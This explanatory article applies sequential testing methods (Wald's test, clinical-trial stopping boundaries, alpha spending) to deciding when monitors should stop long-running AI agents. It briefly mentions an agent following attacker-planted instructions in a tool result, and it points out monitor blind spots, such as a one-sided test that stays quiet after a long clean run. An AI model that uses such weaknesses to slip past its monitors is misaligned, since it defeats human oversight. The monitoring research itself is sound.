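# Sequential testing methods for deciding when a long-running AI agent should stop

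## Repeated checks on a running agent and the errors they cause

Sequential testing is the branch of statistics in which the analyst decides, as each new piece of data arrives, whether to stop or continue. Abraham Wald developed its best-known method during the Second World War. The online textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* says that his September 1943 report had only restricted circulation because the US National Defense Research Committee wanted to keep the method from the enemy. Medical researchers later adopted the idea for clinical trials, where continuing after the answer is clear gives some patients the worse treatment.

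An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learn then Bet* that agents now commonly run for hundreds of steps with hardly any human supervision. The people who pay for a run, or who are responsible for what the agent does, would like to end a bad run early, but every check adds another chance of mistakenly ending a good one.

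### A session, its looks and its scores

Anthropic's documentation for a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the source and test files. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In the fourth, it sends the user a short message about the fix. Everything from the request to that message is one session, which papers also call a trajectory, episode or run.

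A look is a check of the session at which a person or a program could stop it. An operator who checks after every turn that uses a tool gets three looks here. Each look needs some measure of how the session is going, usually a number called the verifier score. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes two common sources of such scores. One is a second language model that grades the work after each step, and the other is a process-reward model, which is trained to predict whether each step is correct. An operator could also use a count of repeated commands or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activity.

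Suppose a verifier would grade the auth.ts session 0.4 after the first turn, 0.3 after the second and 0.9 after the third, and the operator stops the session at any score below 0.35. The session then ends after the second turn, one step before the edit that would have fixed the bug. The second score was low because the agent was still reading files, which left little progress to grade, even though nothing had gone wrong.

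### Three reasons to stop

An operator may want to stop a session that is going to fail, to avoid running its remaining steps. Sadhuka and colleagues study this case. Every complete session has a correct or an incorrect final output, and the task is to predict which it will be from the scores so far.

Predicting harm is different from predicting failure, because an agent can do damage while making good progress on its task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) includes a case in which an agent reads a tool result containing instructions planted by an attacker, and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will follow them. A correct alarm is of little use after the harmful action, so timing matters here in a way it does not when a session will only fail at its task.

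The session may also have already finished its useful work. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. This extra work made up 42% of the cost of those sessions in one scaffold (the program that runs the loop) and 66% in another. In 80–87% of cases in the first scaffold, the agent then submitted the patch it already had. In the rest, the patch changed for better or worse, and a rule that stops at the first pass gives up those changes.

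A score built for one of these purposes may not work for another. A verifier that predicts whether tests will pass can miss a planted instruction, and a harm monitor doesn't measure whether the patch is finished. The first step is therefore to define which sessions should have been left alone. Chen and colleagues do this in hindsight, by examining the complete session, run without intervention, and judging whether the agent could have continued without help.

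### Hypothesis tests, false alarms and missed failures

A hypothesis test uses noisy evidence to choose between two descriptions of the world. One is the null hypothesis, the default, which is kept unless the evidence against it is strong. The other is the alternative hypothesis. For example, the null might be that a coin is fair, and the test might reject it if at least nine of ten tosses come out the same. A fair coin does that 2.1% of the time, so this is how often the test wrongly rejects the null when the coin is fair. Statisticians usually fix the permitted rate of such mistakes in advance, often at 5%, and call it α (alpha). Many tests report a p-value, which is the probability, if the null is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Rejecting the null whenever p falls below 0.05 gives a 5% error rate, provided the analyst tests only once.

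The null hypothesis is that the agent's session is healthy, meaning it would end acceptably if left alone. The alternative is that the session is failing. Rejecting the null means raising an alarm.

| | Alarm at some look | No alarm at any look |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy session | False alarm | Correctly left to run |
| Failing session | Correct detection | Missed failure |

Power is the share of failing sessions that trigger an alarm. The session-level false-alarm rate is the probability that a healthy session triggers at least one alarm at any of its looks. Sadhuka and colleagues write the requirement as

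Pr(M_t > c for some look t, given a healthy session) ≤ α,

where M_t is the evidence of failure after look t and c is the alarm threshold. The words "for some look" carry the whole difficulty. Neither error rate means much without the other, since a rule that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero and no power at all.

### From 5% per look to 40% per session

Suppose each look at a healthy session has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, and the looks are independent. The session passes ten looks with probability 0.95^10, or 0.599, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 40.1%. For n looks with error rate p each, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With the same 5% error rate, it is 22.6% for five looks, 64.2% for twenty and 99.8% for 120.

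Suppose instead that the looks are perfectly dependent, so the verifier misjudges the same 5% of healthy sessions at every look, perhaps those in an unfamiliar programming language. The session-level false alarm rate is then 5% after ten looks, the same as after one.

If each of n looks has a false-alarm rate of p, the session-level rate lies between p and min(1, np), however the looks depend on one another. Gao applies this standard relation in an audit of probe-based alarms. The lower limit holds because a false alarm at the first look counts against the session whatever later looks show. The upper limit comes from adding the rates of all the looks, which counts every wrongly stopped session at least once. The sum is exact when no session has a false alarm at more than one look, so ten looks at 5% can wrongly stop half of the healthy sessions. That is more than independent looks would stop,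 although people often treat independence as the worst case.

Measuring the error rate per session therefore requires counting whole healthy sessions with at least one alarm. The error rate per look, however precise, does not determine this rate, and neither does a measure of how well the verifier ranks bad steps above good ones.

Suppose a monitor checks each of 1,000 sessions ten times, 800 of the sessions are healthy, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm. About 321 healthy sessions will trigger an alarm, so even if the monitor also catches all 200 failing sessions, most of its alarms will be false. A session checked twenty times runs a much higher risk of a false alarm than one checked five times. False alarms therefore fall most heavily on long sessions, which have the most finished work to lose.

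### Retesting one growing set of data

The same problem arises in clinical trials, but it is milder because each look usually re-analyses all the data so far. The tenth test shares nine tenths of its data with the ninth, so the two rarely disagree. With equally spaced looks, the test statistics at look j and a later look k have a correlation of √(j/k), which is 0.95 for the ninth and tenth looks and 0.32 for the first and tenth.

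Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how repeated testing affects the error rate. According to *Sequential Analysis*, they found that when every test is at the 5% level, the error rate is 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the same series in rounded form, with 19% after ten looks. The table lists these figures alongside the other cases.

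| Looks at 5% each | Perfectly dependent | One growing data set | Independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 19% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 25% | 64.2% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 37% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 53% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Two sources give similar false-positive rates for ten repeated tests on a growing data set. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's result for ten unadjusted tests as nearly 20%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated an imaginary school experiment 20,000 times, with a test after every ten pupils per group, and found a rate of 19.5% after ten tests and 37.6% after 100.

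They assume two-sided, equally spaced tests and normally distributed measurements of known variance, as Pocock notes. Pocock expected broadly similar results for other kinds of data. For yes-or-no outcomes in matched pairs, however, a table in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives an error of only 5.5% after ten pairs and 22.7% after 100, with a test after each pair. This is partly because no result can reach the 5% level with fewer than six pairs, so the earliest tests add no error.

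*Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that the error rate approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit. The test statistic keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. This happens very slowly, so almost half of the true null hypotheses have still not been rejected after a thousand looks.

Probably none of the columns applies exactly to an agent. A verifier that rereads the whole session at every look will produce strongly related scores, while one that grades only the latest action may come closer to independence. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for treating a deployed model as a dependent process, in which each prompt may depend on earlier answers and tool results. Such a process may not behave like a running average of independent patients, so the clinical-trial column's 19%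 for ten looks is only a guess when applied to an agent.

### Optional stopping

Optional stopping means using the data seen so far to decide when to stop collecting or checking. *Sequential Analysis* uses the term more narrowly, for repeated testing at an unadjusted significance level such as 5%, and reserves "sequential analysis" for designs that lower the level at each look to limit the overall error rate. Optional stopping in the broader sense is an error only when the analyst then reports the error rate of a test done once.

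A monitor that can end sessions does optional stopping by design. It ends a session at the first check where the evidence crosses the threshold, even if the session would have recovered by the next check. Repeated checks therefore increase the chance of stopping a healthy session by mistake. They also increase power, the chance of stopping a failing one, which makes frequent checking attractive.

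Stopping a session also removes the evidence that would show whether the stop was correct. If the operator ends the auth.ts session at the second turn, nobody sees the tests pass at the third. The log shows an alarm and an unfinished task, just as it would if the alarm had been correct. To measure the false-alarm rate in live use, an operator has to let at least some sessions continue after an alarm.

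### Limits on turns and tokens

Developers commonly stop agents with fixed caps, which are cruder than any test. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer cap the number of turns or the money spent, and without a cap the loop runs until the model finishes. In the auth.ts example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the agent before the edit. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to a similar toolkit, describes a turn limit that raises an error once a session exceeds it. Researchers also use caps. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) set limits of 120 commands, $5 and 2,400 seconds per turn of work in one scaffold, and applied only the time limit in another.

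A cap is useful for limiting spending, but as a test of whether a session is healthy, it uses only the session's length. Its false-alarm rate is the share of healthy sessions that need more than the permitted number of turns, which varies with the task and the model. In *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark with limits of 30 turns and $1 per round, agents almost never reached the cost limit, but some models often ran out of turns. A cap also misses failures in which an agent quickly submits a wrong answer and ends the session itself.

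Even the wording of a request can push a session that would succeed closer to its turn cap. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, gave an agent the same five coding tasks with descriptions of varying detail. Reducing a full specification to a bare user story raised the number of turns to success by 16.4% but had no measurable effect on the share of runs that solved the task. A cap just high enough for sessions with full specifications would therefore stop some sessions with barer descriptions, even though these were about as likely to succeed. Some published rules set the cap low. *EET* (2026) describes one that sets the limit at the 25th percentile of past turn counts and allows a single extension, to the 50th. If agents took as many turns as before, half of all sessions would reach the second limit.

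An operator could control the false alarm rate by setting the cap at the 95th percentile of the lengths of past healthy sessions. About 5% of future healthy sessions would then exceed the cap, as long as the tasks and the agent stay the same. This method would not guarantee any level of power. The round-number caps in common use don't guarantee a false alarm rate either.

### Two questions about any stopping rule

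A stopping rule can keep its stated error rate over a whole session and still leave the user worse off. Suppose a rule with a session-level false-alarm rate of exactly 5% and a power of 60% is applied to the same 1,000 sessions, of which 800 are healthy and 200 are failing. It stops 40 healthy sessions and 120 failing ones. If stopping a failing session saves $2 of computing and redoing a healthy one costs $10, the user saves $240 but spends $400, a net loss of $160. If redoing a healthy session cost $5 instead, the user would gain $40.

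A rule can also fail to meet its stated error rate and still be useful, for instance if an alarm only prompts a person to glance at the screen while the session continues. One can check the error rate by counting alarms in healthy sessions. The rule's benefit also depends on what happens after an alarm and on the value of the work lost and saved.

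## What is proved about Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Checking the data repeatedly raises the error rate because the analyst reuses a threshold meant for a single test. The thresholds in Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) already account for a check after every observation.

The test grew out of US Navy trials of projectiles. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the standard design fixed the number of firings in advance, say at 1,000, and Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer much sooner. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then at a wartime statistics group at Columbia University, couldn't fully solve the problem and took it to Wald. In a recollection quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wallis said that Wald first guessed such tests would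 be less powerful than the existing ones, but phoned a day later to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to make them. Wald then set out the theory in a 70-page paper, *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

### The running likelihood ratio

The test needs two fully specified hypotheses, here one for a healthy session and one for a failing session. Each must give a probability for every result a look could produce. After each look, the analyst updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are if the session is failing than if it is healthy. For independent looks the ratio is a product,

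Λ_n = [f₁(x₁)/f₀(x₁)] × … × [f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n)],

where x_i is the result of look i, f₁ is its probability in a failing session and f₀ its probability in a healthy one. The ratio starts at 1. With a target false-alarm rate α and a target missed-failure rate β, Wald's rule is:

- raise an alarm and stop if Λ_n ≥ (1 − β)/α;
- declare the session healthy and stop if Λ_n ≤ β/(1 − α);
- otherwise take another look.

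Suppose a verifier flags a step with probability 0.1 if the session is healthy and 0.3 if it is failing, and the operator chooses α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. The boundaries are then 0.90/0.05 = 18 and 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. A flag multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a step without a flag multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 0.778. One flag therefore outweighs four clean steps but not five. A session that opens with three flags reaches 27 and triggers an alarm at once, while one that opens with nine clean steps falls to 0.104 and passes as healthy. Most sessions wander for longer. This one ends in an alarm at the eighth look:

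| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ratio | 0.78 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 4.23 | 12.70 | 9.88 | 29.64 |

### Why the boundaries limit both errors

Every history of flags that ends with a ratio of 18 or more is at least 18 times as probable in a failing session as in a healthy one. The combined probability of these histories can't exceed 1 in failing sessions, so it can't exceed 1/18, or 5.6%, in healthy ones. A history that ends at the lower boundary is at most 0.105 times as probable in a failing session as in a healthy one, so by the same argument at most 10.5% of failing sessions can end that way. The proof doesn't depend on the number of looks, so the limits hold for any number.

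Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives slightly tighter general inequalities. If U and L are the upper and lower boundaries and α′ and β′ are the error rates that the test actually has, then

α′ ≤ (1 − β′)/U and β′ ≤ L(1 − α′).

The limits of 5.6% and 10.5% are slightly above the targets of 5% and 10%. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's boundaries guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β, so one rate can exceed its target if the other is below its target. Some teaching material, such as the lecture notes *Wald’s Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, incorrectly presents the same boundaries as keeping both error rates within their targets.

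An operator who needs both guarantees can instead use the boundaries 1/α and β, which are 20 and 0.10 in the example. This lengthens the test only slightly in this case, since a session that starts with clean steps needs ten of them to pass as healthy instead of nine.

Wald derived his boundaries as if the ratio always landed exactly on one of them. In practice it jumps past, as it did from 9.88 to 29.64 in the table. Statisticians call this overshoot, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) identifies it as the reason Wald's thresholds are inexact. Overshoot usually makes the test more cautious than the operator asked for. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 tests with target error rates of 5% and 10% and found actual rates of 1.2% and 2.2%. Each observation was so informative that the tests ended after an average of 1.59 observations, usually well beyond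 the boundary. Wald expected his approximation to require extra observations but not to raise either error rate appreciably.

Fischer and Ramdas reduce the number of observations the test needs. At each step, they multiply the new evidence by the largest factor that still preserves the false-alarm guarantee. They can do this because any evidence beyond the boundary is wasted. In their simulations with normally distributed data and no lower boundary, this saved 3.4% to 11.8% of the observations.

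### How long the test takes

The expected length follows from the logarithm of the ratio, which turns the product into a sum. Each flag adds 1.099 and each clean step subtracts 0.251, so the average change per look is −0.1163 in a healthy session and +0.1537 in a failing one. By Wald's identity, the expected total at the end equals the expected number of looks times the average change per look. This still holds with the stopping rule because whether look j happens depends only on the looks before it.

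If we ignore overshoot, the log-likelihood ratio for a healthy session ends at ln 18 = 2.890 with probability 0.05 and at ln 0.105 = −2.251 with probability 0.95. The average end point is −1.994, and dividing it by the average change per look, −0.1163, gives an expected 17.1 looks. For a failing session, the average end point is 0.90 × 2.890 − 0.10 × 2.251 = 2.376, and dividing it by 0.1537 gives 15.5 looks. A test with a fixed number of looks and the same two error rates needs about 29 looks by the usual normal approximation.

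These figures are somewhat flattering. Flags come in whole numbers and one flag is a big jump, so overshoot matters. Adding up the probabilities of all possible flag histories gives exact values:

| | Approximate | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 3.3% |
| Missed-failure rate | 10% | 9.3% |
| Expected looks, healthy session | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| Expected looks, failing session | 15.5 | 18.4 |
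| Looks in a fixed-length test | 29 | 33 |

The sequential test still needs about 44% fewer observations on average, because the exact fixed-length test is longer too. Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives an average reduction of 50% or more in many cases.

The test takes 18 looks on average, but some sessions need many more, and an agent may finish before the test reaches a decision. After 20 looks, 25% of healthy sessions and 30% of failing ones are still between the boundaries. If every session ended at that point, the test would have caught only 63% of the failing ones, compared with 91% in the table, and the false-alarm rate would be 2.3%. Ending the test early cannot add false alarms, but it can greatly reduce power, so the 90% power used to set the boundaries is the wrong figure for 20-step sessions.

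### The optimality theorem and its assumptions

The strongest result about the test is that no other test whose two error rates are at least as low has a smaller expected number of observations, under either hypothesis. Wald and Wolfowitz proved this in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948). The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call the result unexpectedly strong. It means that a test cannot decide faster on average on failing sessions by being slower on healthy ones without raising an error rate.

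The theorem assumes two simple hypotheses, each of which fixes the probabilities completely, as "flags at a rate of exactly 0.1" does. It also assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed, so every look has the same flag probability whatever came before. The theorem compares tests at the SPRT's actual error rates. In the example, the SPRT is the shortest test for rates of 3.3% and 9.3%, but another test may be shorter if the operator accepts 5% and 10%.

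Real sessions needn't match either hypothesis, and the test can take longer when the true flag rate lies between the two hypothesised rates. For example, an agent that is struggling but might recover could trigger flags at a rate of 0.19, at which the evidence favours neither hypothesis on average. The expected length is then about 24 looks, again ignoring overshoot, compared with 17 and 15 at the two hypothesised rates. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows the same effect in a test of whether a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.6. The average test takes 137.7 tosses if the chance is 0.5 and 139.3 if it is 0.6, but 234.5 if it is 0.55.

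For some pairs of hypotheses, Wald's test takes longer on average than a fixed-length test when the true value lies between them, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT, published in 1976, addresses this by running two tests at once, each comparing one of the original hypotheses with a value in between. If that value is chosen well and the permitted error rates are small, the 2-SPRT's worst average length is close to the minimum possible.

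### Steps that depend on each other

An agent's steps are rarely independent. A wrong assumption at step 4 can cause trouble at steps 5, 6 and 7, and the verifier may flag all of them. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that verifier scores in general are not usually independent draws from one fixed distribution.

Suppose three detectors read the same log, so that all three report an incident or none does. Incidents occur with probability 0.1 per step in a healthy session and 0.3 in a failing one. An operator who treats the three reports as independent multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 for each incident, so a single incident at the first look exceeds the threshold of 18 and stops the session. This happens in 10% of healthy sessions, which is already twice the false-alarm rate permitted for the whole session. If the test continues past the first look, the false-alarm rate reaches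 about 17%.

The correct factor for the three reports is 3, because the second and third add no information to the first. With that factor, the error limits hold again. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* confirms that the two inequalities remain true for dependent observations, provided the ratio compares the probabilities of the whole sequence under each hypothesis. The lecture notes *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* work through such a case: an inspector draws items from a population without putting them back, so each draw changes the odds of the next. The inspector can calculate those odds exactly, but an agent's operator would have to estimate the probability of a verifier flag given everything that has happened in the session, because nobody has a formula for it.

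Dependence between observations does invalidate the simple formula for expected length, along with the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem. The statistician T. L. Lai recovered part of the theorem. According to the review of Lai's work in *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), the SPRT remains nearly optimal for dependent data if the log-likelihood ratio, divided by the number of observations, approaches a fixed value fast enough under each hypothesis. The result is asymptotic, so it describes tests with very small error rates, which need many observations. A coding agent that spends ten steps reading files, five editing and three running tests probably doesn't supply evidence at a steady rate, so the result gives little reason to expect the SPRT to be nearly optimal in short sessions.

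People use the version that assumes independence anyway because it is simple. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies the SPRT to decide when a debate between language models has settled. It assumes independence, then examines how real debates violate that assumption.

### The lower boundary in a session that continues

When the test crosses the lower boundary, it declares the session healthy and stops looking. That suits an inspector of shells, because a batch of shells doesn't change after the inspector accepts it, but an agent keeps working. In the flag example, the test declares 39% of healthy sessions and 4% of failing ones healthy at the ninth look. If one of these sessions has 100 steps, nobody watches the other 91, and the error limits don't cover a failure that starts during them.

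A monitor can avoid this by dropping the lower boundary. Setting β = 0 in Wald's formulas gives an upper boundary of 1/α and a lower boundary of zero, which the ratio never reaches in the flag example. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm if the ratio ever reaches 20 and otherwise keeps watching until the session ends. Every history that ends in an alarm is at least 20 times as probable in a failing session as in a healthy one, so the session-level false-alarm rate is at most 5% no matter how long the session runs. The same limit follows from Ville's inequality, a more general result about running measures of evidence.

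If the session is failing from the start and the flag rates are correct, this one-sided test will eventually raise an alarm with probability 1. The average wait is about 19.5 looks, ignoring overshoot. The two-sided test averaged 15.5 looks, partly because it stops early without an alarm in some failing sessions. Fischer and Ramdas cite a result that the one-sided test is also optimal, in the sense that no test with an equal or lower false-alarm rate raises the alarm sooner on average in failing sessions.

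However, a long run of clean steps makes the one-sided test slow to raise an alarm later. After 50 clean steps, the ratio is about 0.0000035, and the verifier would have to flag 15 steps in a row to bring it up to 20. The 5% limit on false alarms still holds, but the monitor is then close to useless against an agent that goes wrong at step 51.

### Testing across separate runs

Both problems largely disappear when each observation is a whole session. For example, a developer who has changed an agent's prompt can check whether the agent still succeeds as often as before by running it repeatedly on the same task, recording each run as a pass or a failure, and stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Each run starts afresh, so the runs are plausibly independent. The lower boundary is also useful here, because the developer has no reason to keep testing an agent that has passed the sequential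 test.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds such a regression test on the SPRT. Its worked example tests a pass rate of 90% against a fall to 80%, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. Bhardwaj reports that a fixed-length test needs 109 runs, while the SPRT needs an expected 52 if the agent has not regressed and 34 if it has.

*AgentAssay* prints formulas that don't produce these numbers. Its expected-length formulas give about 54 runs in both cases, so the figure of 34 for a worsened agent looks like a mistake. The formula cited for the fixed-length test gives 190 because it is two-sided and allows for uncertainty in two pass rates, although the example has only one to estimate. A one-sided test of a single pass rate against 90% needs about 101 runs. Compared with that test, the SPRT saves a little under half of the runs, which is consistent with the flag example. According to Bhardwaj, a complex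 run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so using 47 fewer runs would save roughly $235 to $705 for each task tested.

*AgentAssay* reports a larger saving in its experiments, with 78% fewer trials. This is possible when an agent's pass rate is far above the threshold. An agent that passes every time clears this test after 20 runs, about a fifth of the number a fixed-size test needs.

Separate runs aren't necessarily independent, because many can fail together if the model provider has an outage or updates the model halfway through the batch. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) addresses a similar problem in online experiments at the software company Atlassian, where people who use a product for weeks produce related measurements. The method gives each user a fixed window, such as seven days, and counts that user once, after the window closes, so each check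 of the data adds new users. According to the paper, separate windows still can't rule out a shock that affects everyone at once.

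## What is proved about interim-analysis boundaries and alpha spending

Wald's test allows a check after every observation, but few clinical trials can check that often. Patients join over months or years, staff have to collect the data before each analysis, and the committee that decides whether to continue may meet only twice a year. Trial statisticians therefore developed group sequential designs, which fix a small number of analyses in advance and set a higher threshold at each one than a single test would use, so that the error rate of the whole trial stays at, say, 5%. An operator who can make only a few verifier calls per session faces a similar problem.

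### How several looks share one error rate

At each look, the statistician compares the two treatment groups and calculates a z-value, the observed difference divided by its standard error. If the treatment has no effect, z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose the same number of new patients arrives before each look. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, write the z-value at look k as

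Z(k) = [Z\*(1) + … + Z\*(k)] / √k,

where Z\*(i) is the z-value from the i-th batch of patients alone. The batches contain different people, so the Z\* values are independent, and this determines the joint distribution of all the looks. A computer can then go through the looks in order and calculate the probability that z crosses the boundary at each look without having crossed it before. These probabilities add up to the trial's false-positive rate. The statistician adjusts the boundary until the total is 5%.

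Many boundaries meet this condition. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. With three looks, for example, *Sequential Analysis* gives a significance level of 2.21% for each. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls in proportion to 1/√k. Stata's *gsbounds*, the manual entry for a command that calculates such boundaries, gives these values for five looks at a two-sided 5%, along with a compromise from a family that Wang and Tsiatis described:

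| Boundary | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 | Extra patients at look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 22.9% |
| Wang–Tsiatis (Δ = 0.25) | 3.19 | 2.69 | 2.43 | 2.26 | 2.14 | 7.2% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 | 2.8% |

The last column compares a trial that runs to its final look with a single-analysis trial of the same power, 80%.

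Pocock's boundary makes early stopping much more likely than O'Brien–Fleming's does. If the treatment works as well as the designers assumed, the trial stops at the first look 15% of the time with Pocock's boundary and 0.05% of the time with O'Brien–Fleming's. However, Pocock's boundary sets a higher threshold at the final analysis. A Pocock trial that finishes with a z-value of 2.2 has failed, although the same z-value would have been enough in a smaller trial with one analysis. O'Brien–Fleming nearly avoids this problem because its final threshold is close to 1.96.

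Trialists mostly prefer the cautious O'Brien–Fleming shape. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 61% of published group sequential trials used rules of this type. In *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026) object that nobody derived the standard shapes from an optimality principle. They calculated the thresholds that minimise the expected number of patients when the treatment works as assumed. These thresholds typically used up much of the permitted error early. They needed 5–10% fewer patients than Pocock's boundary and 25–35% fewer than O'Brien–Fleming's.

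This calculation suits an operator who wants to save computing, but it assumes that early data are as informative as late data. In the auth.ts example, the verifier's score was low at the second turn only because the agent was still reading files. An early threshold strict enough to keep such scores from stopping the agent may be worth some extra steps.

### Stopping for futility

A trial can also stop because the treatment is unlikely to succeed. *An aid to data monitoring in long-term clinical trials* bases this judgment on the probability, given the results so far, that the treatment will prove superior at the planned end. A futility boundary is instead a z-value below which the trial stops without rejecting the null hypothesis.

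A Stata example adds such a boundary to the Wang–Tsiatis design above. The trial can't stop for futility at the first look. It stops at the second if z is within 0.37 of zero, at the third if it is within 1.09, and at the fourth if it is within 1.63. At the fifth look, the two boundaries meet at 2.07.

That final threshold is lower than the 2.14 in the table because the futility boundary is binding. Some trials of useless treatments would have started badly and later crossed the upper boundary by luck. Stopping them early for futility prevents these false positives, so the statistician can lower the upper boundary and still keep the error rate within 5%. The committee must then obey the futility boundary, since continuing past it could raise the error rate above 5%. With a non-binding boundary, the statistician sets the upper thresholds as if futility stopping did not exist, so the committee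 can ignore the futility boundary without exceeding the error limit.

The term "futility" is confusing when applied to an agent because it suggests a hopeless session, which should trigger an alarm. Here the null hypothesis is that the session is healthy, so crossing the futility boundary ends the checking and lets the agent continue. This saves verifier calls but, like Wald's lower boundary, leaves the rest of the session unchecked. A non-binding boundary is safer because the operator can resume checking later.

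### The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial

One of the first large trials to use the O'Brien–Fleming boundary tested propranolol, a beta-blocker, in 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack. It began in 1978 and was due to end in June 1982, with seven looks at the number of deaths. *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* (Friedman, DeMets and Hardy) explains that the monitoring board wanted a boundary that was strict early, when the numbers were small and the patients perhaps unrepresentative. The board also wanted a final threshold close to the usual one, which would be easier to explain to doctors.

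The table combines the death counts and z-values from *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996), a software guide, with the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for seven looks.

| | May 1979 | Oct 1979 | Mar 1980 | Oct 1980 | Apr 1981 | Oct 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths so far | 56 | 77 | 126 | 177 | 247 | 318 |
| z-value | 1.68 | 2.24 | 2.37 | 2.30 | 2.34 | 2.82 |
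| Threshold | 5.46 | 3.86 | 3.15 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 2.23 |

A threshold of 1.96 at every look would have stopped the trial in October 1979, after only 77 deaths. Pocock's threshold for seven looks, about 2.49, would have stopped it at the same meeting as the O'Brien–Fleming boundary.

Besides the boundary crossing, the board considered how likely the result was to change and a consent form that promised to end the study as soon as the drug proved beneficial. Some unanswered questions favoured continuing, including whether the benefit would last beyond three years. According to Friedman and colleagues, the board recommended stopping in a closely divided vote, and the trial ended nine months early.

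### Spending the error a little at a time

The trial also exposed a weakness in fixed designs. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary assumes equal amounts of new evidence between looks, but the board met on calendar dates. Only 21 people died between its first two meetings, compared with 71 between its last two. The design also provided no threshold for an extra meeting.

Gordon Lan and David DeMets published a solution in 1983, called alpha spending. The statistician treats the permitted error as a budget and fixes in advance only how fast the trial may spend it. The information fraction t measures progress. It is the share of the planned total evidence gathered so far, such as patients observed divided by patients planned, or deaths observed divided by deaths expected. A spending function α(t) gives the total error the trial may have used by then. It starts at 0 and reaches the full α at t = 1.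 DeMets and Lan give two standard functions:

- O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2}/√t)
- Pocock type: α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x, and z_{α/2} is the value that a standard normal exceeds with probability α/2. For a two-sided 5% test, programs commonly apply the function to 2.5% on each side. At t = 0.5, the first formula then divides 2.241 by √0.5 to get 3.170. A standard normal value exceeds 3.170 with probability 0.00076, so the trial is allowed to have used 0.15% on each side by then, or 0.31% in all.

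| Information fraction | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming type: error used so far | 0.0015% | 0.31% | 1.93% | 5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming type: threshold | 4.33 | 2.96 | 2.36 | 2.01 |
| Pocock type: error used so far | 1.79% | 3.10% | 4.14% | 5% |
| Pocock type: threshold | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.35 |

The Pocock-type thresholds come from *Spending functions*, a chapter of the gsDesign software manual. They are almost the same as Pocock's original threshold for four looks, 2.36.

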